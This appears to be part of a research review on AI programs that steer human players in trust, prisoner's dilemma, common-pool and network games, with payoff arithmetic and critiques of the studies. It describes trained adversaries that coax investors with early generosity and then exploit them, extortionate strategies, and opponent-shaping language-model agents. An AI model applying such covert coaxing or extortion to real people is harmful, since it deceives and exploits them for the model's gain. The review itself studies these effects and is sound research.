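In the multi-round trust task, the player has a visible partner. In each of ten rounds, the player invests up to 20 units, the investment is tripled, and the adversary, as trustee, returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues paid players $0.01 per unit, so someone who kept all 20 units in every round would earn $2, about eight times what a player choosing at random would expect to earn in the two-option game.

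*Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) dates the first trust game to a 1988 paper by Camerer and Weigelt. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe gave the game its usual form, the investment game, in 1995. King-Casas and colleagues (2005) had the same two people play it repeatedly, so that each could build a reputation with the other.

### The arithmetic of a round

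Write I for the investment and r for the share of the tripled sum that the trustee returns. Then

investor's earnings = 20 − I + 3rI

trustee's earnings = 3I − 3rI.

Together they earn 20 + 2I, so each unit sent adds two units to the total, and the repayment only decides who gets them. The investor makes a profit on the investment if r is more than one third. The two sides earn the same in a round if

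r = (4I − 20) / (6I).

| Investment | Repayment that equalises the round | Each side earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 15 |
| 8 | 25% | 18 |
| 10 | 33% | 20 |
| 20 | 50% | 30 |

If the investor sends fewer than 5 units, they stay ahead even if the trustee keeps everything. Because the trustee has only five repayment levels, it can equalise earnings within a single round only when the investor sends 5, 8 or 20 units. For other investments, it has to balance one round against another. For example, if the investor sends 10 units three times, the trustee can equalise total earnings by returning 25% twice and 50% once.

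Simple game theory predicts that nobody will invest. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing in round ten, so an investor who foresees this sends nothing in that round. The trustee then has no reason to repay in round nine, and the same argument runs back to round one. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018) point out in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* that real players behave differently. In the games they analysed, investors sent about half their money on average.

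### Why exploitation takes planning

The 232 people who played with the random trustee generally sent more after it had returned a larger share in the previous round. This fits wider evidence from Duncan and colleagues, who combined 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found that the partner's repayment rate was by far the strongest influence on how investments changed during a game. A trustee can therefore strongly influence investments through its repayments, but larger repayments cost it money.

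A hypothetical investor starts by sending 8 units. If the trustee repays 50% or more, the investor sends 4 more units the next time, up to the limit of 20. If the trustee repays 25%, the investor sends the same amount again, and if it repays nothing, the investor sends 4 fewer.

| Trustee's plan | Trustee earns in round one | Trustee earns in ten rounds | Investor earns in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
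| Never repay | 24 | 36 | 188 |
| Repay 25% until the last round, then nothing | 18 | 186 | 174 |
| Repay 50% for three rounds, 25% for six, then nothing | 12 | 384 | 168 |

The plan that earns the least in the first round earns the most over the whole game. An adversary trained to maximise its earnings in each round separately would never repay. In all three cases, the investor would have ended up with more by keeping the money and finishing with 200 units.

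Dezfouli and colleagues call the adversary trained for high earnings MAX and the one trained for equal earnings FAIR.

| | MAX | FAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Human investors | 209 | 155 |
| Early rounds | High repayments, up to 75% when the investor sends little | High repayments when the investor sends little |
| Later rounds | A sharp cut in repayments | Repayments in keeping with the size of the investment |
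| Last round | No repayment | Whatever helps to balance the totals |
| Result | Earned more than the random trustee or FAIR | Left a smaller earnings gap than the random trustee or MAX |

It makes economic sense for MAX to return a large share to people who send little. If the investor sends 4 units, returning 75% of the tripled sum instead of 25% costs the trustee 6 units. A trustee that later keeps 75% of the tripled sum earns 2.25 units for each unit invested, so it recovers the 6 units if later investments rise by about 2.7 units in total. If the investor already sends all 20 units, returning 75% instead of 25% costs 30 units and can't raise the investment further.

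*Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) had found the same pattern with simulated players whose reasoning was specified by hand. Trustees that planned further ahead first returned more than an equal split, which the paper calls coaxing, and later exploited the investor. Trustees that planned only two rounds ahead built up less trust because they began exploiting too early. MAX arrived at a similar policy without anyone programming it to coax.

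### Higher earnings are not the same as influence

Both adversaries beat their comparisons with P < 0.001. Dezfouli and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is meant for paired observations, but different people played in each condition. They used the rank-sum test, which suits independent groups, for the go/no-go task, so "signed-rank" may be a slip in the write-up here.

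A harder problem is that the tests compare MAX with a random trustee, and MAX can earn more than that trustee just by repaying less. If investors sent 10 units in every round whatever happened, a trustee that chose among the five repayments at random would earn 150 units on average, and one that always returned 25% would earn 225 without influencing anyone. A trustee that never repaid anything would earn 300 units from the same investors. In simulation, the versions of MAX that the researchers tried earned roughly 260 to 300 units, and the chosen one did slightly worse against people.

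Real investors respond to repayments, however, so investments would probably fall if a trustee repaid little from the start. If MAX achieved anything, it was keeping investments up while repaying little. To measure this, the researchers would have to compare investments under MAX with those under a trustee that returned the same average share in random order. Dezfouli and colleagues tested earnings and earnings gaps instead.

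The evidence of influence is somewhat more direct for FAIR, because people increased their investments over the rounds as FAIR repaid them. Showing how much of the increase FAIR caused would still require a comparison with the change under the random trustee.

### What the fair trustee does for the investor

The researchers included FAIR to show that their method could also encourage cooperation. FAIR also has to plan ahead, because an investor who sends nothing in the first round goes 20 units ahead, and the trustee can't respond until a later round. If the investor later sends all 20 units, returning 25% gives the trustee 45 units and the investor 15, which more than makes up the difference.

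This gives FAIR a reason to raise investments, and higher investments increase the total that both sides share. Dezfouli and colleagues note that FAIR's response to a given investment changed during the game, so it was not simply balancing each round separately. When the investor sent about 10 units, FAIR returned about 30%, close to the third that would equalise the two sides' earnings in that round. The 30% must be an average over different repayments, because it is not one of the five repayment levels.

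FAIR's inputs did not include the two sides' earnings so far. It had to infer them mainly from the learner model's state, although that model was trained only to predict investments. The researchers also sorted investments into five ranges, such as 9 to 12 units, although equalising the two sides' earnings in a round takes a 30% repayment at 9 units and 39% at 12. Adding these earnings totals to the inputs would have been easy and would probably have reduced the gap.

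An equal split can leave the investor worse off than keeping everything. In a round that FAIR equalises, each side earns 10 + I, so an investor who sends 8 units ends up with 18, less than the original 20. If the random trustee chose its five repayments equally often, it returned half the tripled sum on average and left the investor with 20 + I/2, which is more than FAIR's equal split at every investment below 20. FAIR's reward also did not depend on the total earned, so ten rounds in which each side earned 18 units would have counted as a perfect result, just like ten rounds at 30 each.

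FAIR's objective is benign in that it leaves neither side far ahead. To help the investor, a designer would have to reward the investor's earnings, or both sides' combined earnings, as well as equality.

### What a small investment can mean

An investor who sends only 4 units may be ungenerous, afraid of risk, punishing a poor repayment, thinking only about this round, or suspecting that the trustee will soon stop repaying. The learner model can predict small investments without distinguishing these reasons.

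Hula, Montague and Dayan tried to separate some of them. Their model represents generosity by a "guilt" parameter α, which lowers the value of earning more than the partner. For the trustee,

value = own earnings − α × (own earnings − investor's earnings),

where the second term applies only when the trustee is ahead. Suppose the investor sends 10 units. Keeping everything gives the trustee 30 units and the investor 10, while returning a third gives each of them 20. A trustee with α = 1 values the first outcome at 10 and the second at 20, so it shares. One with α = 0.4 values them at 22 and 20, so it keeps the money unless sharing will pay off in later rounds. The dividing line is α = 0.5, because each unit returned costs the trustee one unit and narrows the gap by two.

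The model also includes a planning horizon (the number of future rounds a player considers) and a level of reasoning about the partner. A level 0 investor tries to work out how guilty the trustee is. A level 1 trustee knows this and can act to look guilty. A level 2 investor knows that the trustee may be pretending.

In simulations with far-sighted players, a level 1 trustee with α = 0.4 began generously and deceived a level 0 investor, who believed almost to the end that the trustee was fair-minded. A level 2 investor stayed cautious and cut its investments soon after the trustee became greedy. But when a level 2 investor planned only two rounds ahead, a level 1 trustee with a longer horizon exploited it for almost the entire game.

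These simulations show what could happen if people reasoned this way, but the evidence that they do is more modest. When Hula and colleagues fitted the model to 195 real pairs, its average prediction loss for investors was 11.7 over ten choices. This means the model typically gave a probability of 31% to the investment a person actually made, compared with 20% for guessing among five ranges.

Estimates of how a person thinks can also depend on the partner. In simulated games with a short-sighted trustee, the fitting procedure often classed far-sighted investors as short-sighted, because planning ahead gained them nothing. Still, people seem to differ in how far ahead they plan. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* used a similar model of the ten-round task and reported longer planning horizons in adults who had received an intervention in early childhood.

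The 2018 paper by Hula, Vilares and colleagues added risk aversion and irritation to the model. Some investors seemed to set aside part of their 20 units and gamble only with the rest, whoever the trustee was. Irritation accounts for sudden breakdowns in cooperation. In one pair, the trustee returned little in rounds three and six, and the investor sent nothing in the round after each. When the earlier model was fitted to that pair, investment fell to zero at those two points in only 11% and 13.5% of simulated games.

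An irritated investor may send nothing, which limits what MAX can do because the trustee then has nothing to repay and can't win the investor back in that round. It isn't clear how well the learner model predicts this reaction, since few investors in its training data would have met a trustee that was generous for several rounds and then stopped.

*(Re)building Cooperation* describes another kind of simulated investor, based on a hidden Markov model of recorded human play. This investor is always in one of three hidden states, each with its own pattern of investments. A model that jumps between states may capture a sudden loss of trust better than one that changes gradually. However, the experiment used the model for the opposite purpose, with people as trustees.

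### Players who suspect a trick

An investor may notice that something is wrong without understanding the trustee's plan. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) built simulated players that can do this. Each player compares its partner's behaviour with what its models of possible partners predict. If the two don't match, it stops relying on its beliefs about the partner and switches to a defensive policy.

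One test of the idea used a repeated ultimatum game. In each round, a sender proposes how to split some money, and a receiver accepts or rejects the split. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. A receiver that starts rejecting offers when it detects an anomaly loses money, but it also makes manipulation expensive for the sender. In simulations, outcomes became more equal and the more sophisticated players exploited their partners less.

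Players give up less by using this defence in the trust task. An investor who stops sending keeps 20 units per round, which is better than investing with a trustee that returns less than a third. MAX's early repayments weaken this defence by making the trustee look like a familiar, cooperative partner until it cuts them. An investor who stops completely also learns nothing more about the trustee, like a player in the two-option game who abandons one side after bad results.

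Suspicion can also lose a player money. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulated a sender that deliberately made its offers look random. A simple receiver concluded that rejecting offers would make no difference, so the sender could then offer very little. A receiver that reasoned more deeply recognised the deception. But when this receiver met a sender that really was simple, it mistook honest behaviour for deception and lost money by reacting to it.

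*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes another simulation, in which buyers disguised what they wanted and sellers learned to reinterpret or ignore their signals. Similarly, an investor who treated every generous repayment as bait would be safe from MAX but would miss the gains from cooperating with FAIR.

Two human experiments are consistent with the idea that some people are warier than others and that wariness can cost them money. *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia* used a 20-round game with a program posing as a person. The program always returned at least what the player had sent, so players could not lose money by sending it, yet lonelier and more paranoid people were less willing to trust the program.

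In *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning*, 168 people played with a generous trustee and a selfish one, which swapped behaviour after 17 rounds with each. Before the swap, people who had experienced more stress in their lives sent less to the selfish trustee but not clearly less to the generous one. This selective caution may have protected them, but its link with stress is only a correlation. Neither experiment used a trustee trained to exploit people.

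### Does it matter whether the partner seems human?

Dezfouli and colleagues do not report what they told players about the trustee. If all three groups received the same description, it can't explain the differences between them, but it could still have affected how much people invested, and therefore how much the adversaries could achieve. The studies in Duncan and colleagues' meta-analysis offer little guidance, because they all presented the partner as human or humanlike.

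In Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, 400 people in the United States played a single round with 10 tokens. The researchers described the other player as either a human or an AI agent, and as either a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent who wants what's best for itself.

| Description of the other player | Tokens sent to a human | Tokens sent to an AI agent |
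|---|---|---|
| Wants what's best for you | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Wants what's best for itself | 4.85 | 3.47 |

The AI label made a difference only when the other player was selfish. The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak (P = 0.04), but it suggests that people may be willing to trust a machine if they think its interests match theirs. They would trust a machine like MAX least if they knew its objective.

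A much larger study, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), found that people were less trusting when they knew a machine was making the decision. Its 2,905 participants played several games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other participant. In the trust game, 74% of choices were trusting when a human decided and 62% when ChatGPT did. Another person received the money either way, so the drop can't simply come from caring less about a machine's earnings. But each player made two decisions, one for a human decision-maker and one for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged players to treat them differently.

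Players who knew that the other person might have handed the decision to ChatGPT, but could not tell whether this had happened, behaved much as they did towards humans. A trustee like MAX might therefore lose little trust if players only suspected it was a machine.

Both of those studies used one-off decisions. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* (Liefooghe, Min and Aarts, 2023) tested repeated play with 101 people, who all played against the same program. Some believed they were playing against the experimenter, whom they had met on a video call, and others knew they were playing against an algorithm. The first group chose to trust their opponent 43% of the time and the second group 23%, and trust fell faster in the second group.

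The program's behaviour affected trust about as much as the label did. People trusted it 42% of the time when it honoured their trust on three rounds in four, and 22% when it did so on one in four. However, the points had no monetary value, and the label's apparently large effect may partly be due to the video call. A third group, who knew they were playing against an algorithm but also had the experimenter present online, trusted it 30% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

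People who are told that a program is human may not believe it. Schotz, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Social versus nonsocial visual cues of trustworthiness uniquely influence trust related behavior*, gave fictitious partners photographs and made players wait 4 to 20 seconds for each reply. They still excluded 42 people, roughly a quarter of those assigned to play with supposed humans, for failing a check on whether they believed the partners were real. If Dezfouli and colleagues presented their trustee as a person, some investors probably didn't believe it.

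The effect of the label also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in one-round trust and prisoner's dilemma games. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated the two alike. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that making an AI seem more human also affected trust differently across countries. Unusually, the researchers told players in its trust game that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points.

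MAX could play against people given the same disclosure. They would probably send less in the first round, but small investments also cost MAX the least to reward. In Liefooghe and colleagues' experiment, the label reduced trust by a similar amount whether the program usually honoured trust or usually abused it. This suggests that a few generous repayments might not overcome the label's effect, although that program never adjusted its repayments to gain players' trust.

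## Cooperation games: programs that extort, reward or redistribute

In the trust task, the investor moves first and the trustee replies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment, and each can exploit the other. Each player either cooperates or defects. These are the usual payoffs, in points, when one of the players is a program:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
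|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 3 each | Program 0, opponent 5 |
| Program defects | Program 5, opponent 0 | 1 each |

Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does (5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, and they would get 3 each if both cooperated. When the same pair play many rounds, each can respond to the other's past choices, so cooperating may earn more points overall. The best-known strategy that responds this way is tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

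### A rule that fixes how the gains are divided

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can impose a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. The extortionate version is

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where s_X is the program's average score per round, s_Y is the opponent's, and P is the payoff for mutual defection, here 1. The number χ is the extortion factor. If χ = 3, the program gains three points above P for every point above P that the opponent gains.

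The program needs to remember only the last round. The table gives one rule that works for χ = 3, which later experiments used with people. D is (program's points − 1) − 3 × (opponent's points − 1).

| Last round | Program's points | Opponent's points | D | Chance that the program cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 9/13 (69%) |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/13 (54%) |
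| Only the program cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 0 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the program's last move, counted as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected, plus D/13. After mutual cooperation, for example, this gives 1 − 4/13 = 9/13. The program's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so D/13, and therefore D, must average zero over a long game, as the equation above states. The opponent can change how often each row of the table comes up, but not this average.

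Press and Dyson proved the result using a determinant, a number calculated from a grid of other numbers. The program's rule makes this determinant zero, so they called such rules zero-determinant strategies.

### Why the opponent should still cooperate

Suppose the opponent always cooperates and the program cooperates on a share x of rounds. The opponent then averages 3x points, and the program averages 3x + 5(1 − x), or 5 − 2x. Putting these into the equation gives

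(5 − 2x) − 1 = 3(3x − 1), so x = 7/11.

The opponent earns 21/11, or about 1.91 points per round, and the program earns 41/11, or about 3.73. The program earns more than it would under mutual cooperation, and the opponent earns much less.

Cooperating is still the opponent's best reply. Mutual defection gives the pair 2 points in total, and the opponent always receives a quarter of anything the pair earns above that. The opponent can therefore gain only by increasing the total, which is highest when the opponent always cooperates. An opponent who always defects ends up with 1 point per round, because this program never cooperates after mutual defection. One who alternates between cooperating and defecting, hoping to catch the program cooperating, averages about 1.58. An opponent who insists on equal scores can get them only if both players average 1 point per round.

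Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that kept adjusting its strategy in small steps that raised its own score. With χ = 5, the opponent ended up cooperating fully in every run they showed, earning 1.59 points to the program's 3.94. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar result for programs built on language models. In one test, a program trained to steer its opponent's learning averaged 2.98 points while the opponent averaged 1.01, compared with 2 each in the baseline.

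People might not give in so easily. Press and Dyson point out that a player who thinks the other side could change its strategy may refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, much as a receiver in the ultimatum game may reject a low offer. Refusing won't bring better terms if the program's rule is fixed.

The equation also doesn't determine how much the opponent cooperates, so only an experiment can show whether people do. An extortionate program can outscore every opponent without influencing any of them. If a person nearly always defects, for example, they will finish with slightly more than 1 point per round, and the program will finish slightly ahead of them.

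### Students who refused the bargain

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested four programs on 60 first-year biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one program, at 10 cents a point, without being told whether the opponent was a person or a machine. Two programs were extortionate, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5. The other two were generous, so any shortfall from 3 points each fell mostly on the program. If a student always cooperated with a generous program, both would earn 3 points per round.

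Both extortionate programs outscored their opponents, as the theory requires, but they scored lower than the generous programs. The harsher extortionate program averaged 1.92 points, compared with 2.37 for the most generous program. Students earned an average of €7.65 against the harsher program and €16.78 against the most generous one.

Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against the extortionate programs, it went from 30.3% to 39.7%, not a significant increase, and a third of the students did not cooperate at all in the last ten rounds.

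For every ten percentage points less that students cooperated with the harsher program, they lost about 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, in which people give up some of their own earnings to reduce those of someone who treats them unfairly. More than half of the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their choices.

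A simpler habit, responding to the opponent's last move, could explain much of the result. Across all four programs, students cooperated 81.1% of the time if the opponent had just cooperated and 22.0% of the time if it had not. A simulated player who followed only these two percentages would cooperate on about 37% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones. That difference is roughly three quarters of the gap that Hilbe and colleagues found, even though the simulated player ignores how the scores compare. The calculation probably overstates the habit's effect, because the two percentages combine students from all the groups, who may have differed in their general willingness to cooperate. But it shows that low cooperation alone is not evidence that people recognised the extortion.

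People also resist extortion by other people. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who used extortion outscored their partners but earned less than generous players did, unless they received a €10 bonus. Their partners often defected even though cooperating would have earned them more.

### What changed in a longer game

Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspected that the German students had needed more time to learn, or would have behaved differently if they had known that they were playing a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), they tested both ideas with 256 students in China, split evenly into eight groups. Each student played 60 or 500 rounds against either the harsher extortionate program or the more generous program from the earlier experiment. They told half of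 the students that the opponent was "a fixed computer program" and the rest only that it was a fixed opponent.

| | Told it was a program | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generous program earned more |
| 500 rounds | Extortionate program earned more | Generous program earned more |

A longer game helped the extortionate program only when students knew what they were playing. When they knew, it averaged 2.94 points per round, compared with 2.26 for the generous program. Students cooperated about equally often with the two (68.4% and 64.5%). Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the program averaged 3.13 points, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation. When students were not told, their cooperation with the extortionate program declined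 over the 500 rounds.

It makes sense that people would need time. After mutual defection, the extortionate program always defects again, so a person who tries cooperating gets 0 points instead of 1. In the next round, the program cooperates only 54% of the time. Someone who tries this once or twice without success may well conclude that cooperating won't improve their score.

Knowing that the opponent is a program could help in two ways. People may not care whether a machine treats them fairly or earns more than they do, since nobody takes the machine's earnings home. They may also realise that they have no strategic reason to punish a fixed program, because punishment won't change its behaviour. The instruction mentioned both the machine and its fixed behaviour, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Adding a group who know they are playing a machine but believe it might adjust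 its terms could help to separate them.

Nationality probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. In the condition most like the German experiment, with 60 rounds and no mention of a program, the generous program also earned more from the Chinese students.

The longer game also exposed a weakness in the generous program. Under the relation it enforces, a person who never cooperates still gets 2.23 points per round, while the program gets only 0.69. Compared with full cooperation, the person loses about a quarter of their points and the program loses over three quarters. The program's average was low because some students defected often enough to hurt it far more than themselves.

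### Recent experiments with responsive partners

Neither study included a neutral program, so it isn't clear how much extortion lowered cooperation and how much generosity raised it. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* has a better baseline, a partner that chose at random. Compared with that partner, a tit-for-tat partner multiplied the odds that people would cooperate by 2.53, which would turn a 50% chance into 72%. A partner that always cooperated had nearly as large an effect. One that always defected multiplied the odds by 0.56, which would turn 50% into 36%. The effects grew over the rounds.

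These programs followed simple rules. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) instead had 234 people play the repeated game with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. The model usually began by cooperating and seldom defected first, but people cooperated only 49% of the time when they couldn't exchange messages with it. Messages made a large difference, and people who could write to their partner tended to reciprocate with a human and to cooperate unconditionally with the model.

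An extortionate program profits most from partners who cooperate unconditionally. GPT-5.2 did not exploit this cooperation, so the experiment doesn't show how long people would have kept cooperating if it had. Nobody had trained GPT-5.2 to steer its partners in this game. The program in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* did learn to steer, but it played only against other programs.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested groups rather than pairs. Three people and one program played ten rounds of a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund. Depending on the group, the program always contributed, matched the others' cooperation or contributed nothing, and the researchers labelled it either a human or an AI. People's cooperation depended on how the group behaved, and the label did not predict it. But players saw only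 the group's total contribution, so an uncooperative machine would have been hard to identify.

### Dividing a common pool

A program that manages a group has options that a single opponent lacks. In Koster and colleagues' common-pool game, a program divides money from a pool among four players. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed its starting size of 200 units. If the program hands out the whole pool, the players can sustain it indefinitely by keeping 29% of what they receive and returning the rest.

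The researchers compared the trained program with three fixed rules. If R is the size of the pool and c_i is what player i returned in the last round, the player receives

e_i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c_i / (total returned by all four).

With w = 1, everyone gets an equal share. A selfish player then has no reason to return anything, because each unit returned adds 1.4 units to the pool but gives the player back only 0.35 units. With w = 0, shares are proportional to what players returned. This rewards returning money, but a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and stay excluded permanently. The mixed rule sets w to 0.5.

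Forty groups of four people played under each rule, and another forty played under the trained program. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in the players' total earnings and is 0 when everyone earned the same.

| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Players still receiving money at the end of those games | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | All four | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | All four | About 0.1 |
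| Proportional | 60% | Never all four | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained program | 65% | All four in more than half | Just over 0.2 |

Players also earned more under the trained program than under any of the fixed rules. Most games under the equal and mixed rules collapsed and left everyone with little, so the low inequality in those games doesn't count in the rules' favour.

A program can sustain the pool without influencing anyone. If all players always returned the same share of what they received, the pool would grow or shrink at the same rate however the program divided it. A rule can therefore do better either by changing how much people return or by sending money to people who return a lot anyway. The proportional rule relies heavily on the second method, and sometimes ends with one player maintaining the pool alone. The trained program kept far more games going with all four players, which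 is harder to explain without a change in how people behaved.

The program stopped giving money to players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It divided money more equally when the pool was full and favoured the players who returned most when it was low. The size of its offers predicted what players returned in the same round better than past returns predicted its offers. Koster and colleagues take this to mean that the program was coaxing players. Some of the link between offers and returns is automatic, though, because players can't return more than they have received.

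The researchers then wrote a simple rule to imitate this policy, using the same formula with w = (R/200)^22. The high exponent keeps the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. It shares only 10% of the money equally at 180 units, and 32% at 190. In a second experiment, this rule did as well as the trained program and produced less inequality. A retrained program later earned players somewhat more than the rule, but again produced more inequality.

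Players preferred the simple rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand. They may have preferred it partly because the researchers had explained how it worked, whereas they told players under the trained program only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained program but fell under the proportional rule, although the instructions now specified exactly how much players could keep without shrinking the pool. So the program's advantage didn't depend on players being new to the game.

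### Choosing who meets whom

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) gave a program influence over players' connections instead of their money. Sixteen people formed a network, and in each of 15 rounds they chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or with none. Cooperating cost 0.05 units of money per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. The program then recommended that some pairs connect and others separate, but players could refuse.

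The researchers trained the program on simulated players that followed fairly simple formulas fitted to human data. They compared it with a network that never changed, with random recommendations, and with a hand-written rule that separated defectors from cooperators. Across these conditions, 69.5% of players cooperated in the first round.

| Recommendations | People | Cooperation in the last round |
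|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random | 208 | 57.0% |
| Separate defectors from cooperators | 176 | 61.2% |
| Trained program | 208 | 77.7% |

The trained program nearly always recommended linking cooperators to each other and breaking links between defectors. It also recommended many links between cooperators and defectors early on, and fewer later. As a result, defectors ended up with a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators, while cooperators had many neighbours of both kinds.

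This arrangement never made defecting less profitable than cooperating. For example, a cooperator with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate, gains 0.80 units and pays 0.50, leaving 0.30. A defector with four neighbours, all cooperating, gains 0.40 and pays nothing. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity may have led defectors to start cooperating. The lower cost could also have contributed, because cooperating costs 0.20 units with four neighbours and 0.50 with ten.

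Differences in when the groups played are unlikely to explain the trained program's results. At least some comparison groups must have played before the groups with the trained program, because the simulated players' formulas came from their data, and later players might have been more cooperative for unrelated reasons. But cooperation fell in two follow-up tests held later still. One used a planner that matched the trained program's number of links but ignored who had cooperated, and the other used a planner that connected as many people as possible.

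A third follow-up planner used a simple rule based on players' last choices and the round number. It recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. With 224 new people, it raised cooperation about as much as the trained program had. In both this study and that of Koster and colleagues, training a neural network produced a useful policy that could then be run without the network.

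*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) combines the two settings: a program allocates resources across a network. All the players were simulated, so the results are at best predictions of how people would behave.

### Threats, rewards, allocation and partner choice

The sizes of these effects aren't comparable because the games differ in payoffs, length and comparison groups, but the patterns of behaviour are easier to compare.

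Threats work poorly when people lose little by refusing. A person who stops cooperating with the harsher extortionate program gives up at most 0.91 points per round, while the program loses 2.73. This balance changes when one player can replace the other. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some human players had this power. Those who behaved extortionately earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. The extortionate players' partners earned 16.1 cents but did not cooperate any less. The comparison groups players by how they behaved, so it doesn't prove that extortion caused the difference, but it fits the idea that people put up with unfair treatment when they have more to lose by resisting.

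D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people who tried to extort others succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own). In other games, cooperation broke down.

The experiments also suggest that fairness depends on more than the final split. In the 500-round games, the extortionate program offered everyone the same unequal terms, but people came to accept them only if they knew it was a program. In McKee and colleagues' networks, people increasingly cooperated even though defectors were earning more. Neither result would be expected from players who care only about money, or from players who object to every unequal outcome.

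Reciprocity influences people more consistently, so how a program responds when cooperation breaks down matters. The generous programs sometimes cooperated after mutual defection. Koster and colleagues' program brought excluded players back with a good offer, and McKee and colleagues' planner introduced defectors to cooperators. The extortionate program left the person to restart cooperation, and the person lost a point with each attempt.

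This follows from the program's equation, in which mutual defection gives D = 0, so the chance of cooperating next stays at zero. A designer could change this by replacing P with 1.5, so that the program takes three quarters of the gains above 1.5 points each. One rule that satisfies the new equation cooperates with probability 1/12 after mutual defection. Against this rule, a fully cooperative opponent would earn 24/11 points and the program 39/11. Testing this rule on people alongside the original would help show whether they had been refusing an unfair bargain or had been stuck in mutual defection. Because the new terms are also slightly better for the opponent, the test would need a third program with similar terms that never restarts cooperation.

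## Games in which the machine can talk

In most of the games so far, the machine chose from a few options, such as four ways of assigning a payment or five sizes of repayment. A machine that can talk has far more to choose from. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 6 × 10^51 strings of 14 words, more than the number of reward schedules in the two-option game, although nearly all of these strings are nonsense.

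Researchers usually write the target into the instructions of an already trained language model rather than train an adversary to search this space. The model has already learned a great deal about how people argue, so it doesn't need a learner model. It also has no quota on how much it can praise one option, and it can make things up unless its instructions forbid it.

The player can also use the conversation to ask for reasons, raise objections and try to work out the machine's aim from its answers. How useful this is may depend on whether the player knows that the machine has an aim, which researchers can hide or disclose.

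### Four designs

| Design | What researchers can randomise | What counts as being steered | Process tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with a persuader | Who the persuader is, and whether the target answer is right | Giving the target answer more often than people who answer alone | Belief change |
| Advice before a paid choice | Which option the adviser promotes | Choosing an option more often when the adviser promotes it | Use of advice |
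| Negotiation and bargaining | Whether a partner is a machine, and what it aims for | Accepting worse terms, or making different moves, than with another partner | Judging offers and promises |
| Hidden-role game | Who has which secret role, and which player is a machine | Voting the way the machine needs | Reading of intentions |

The options in these games are rarely equally appealing, so an even split is not a useful baseline. Randomising which option the machine argues for solves this problem, because any average difference between the two groups' choices then comes from the arguments.

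### Choosing a fund on a chatbot's advice

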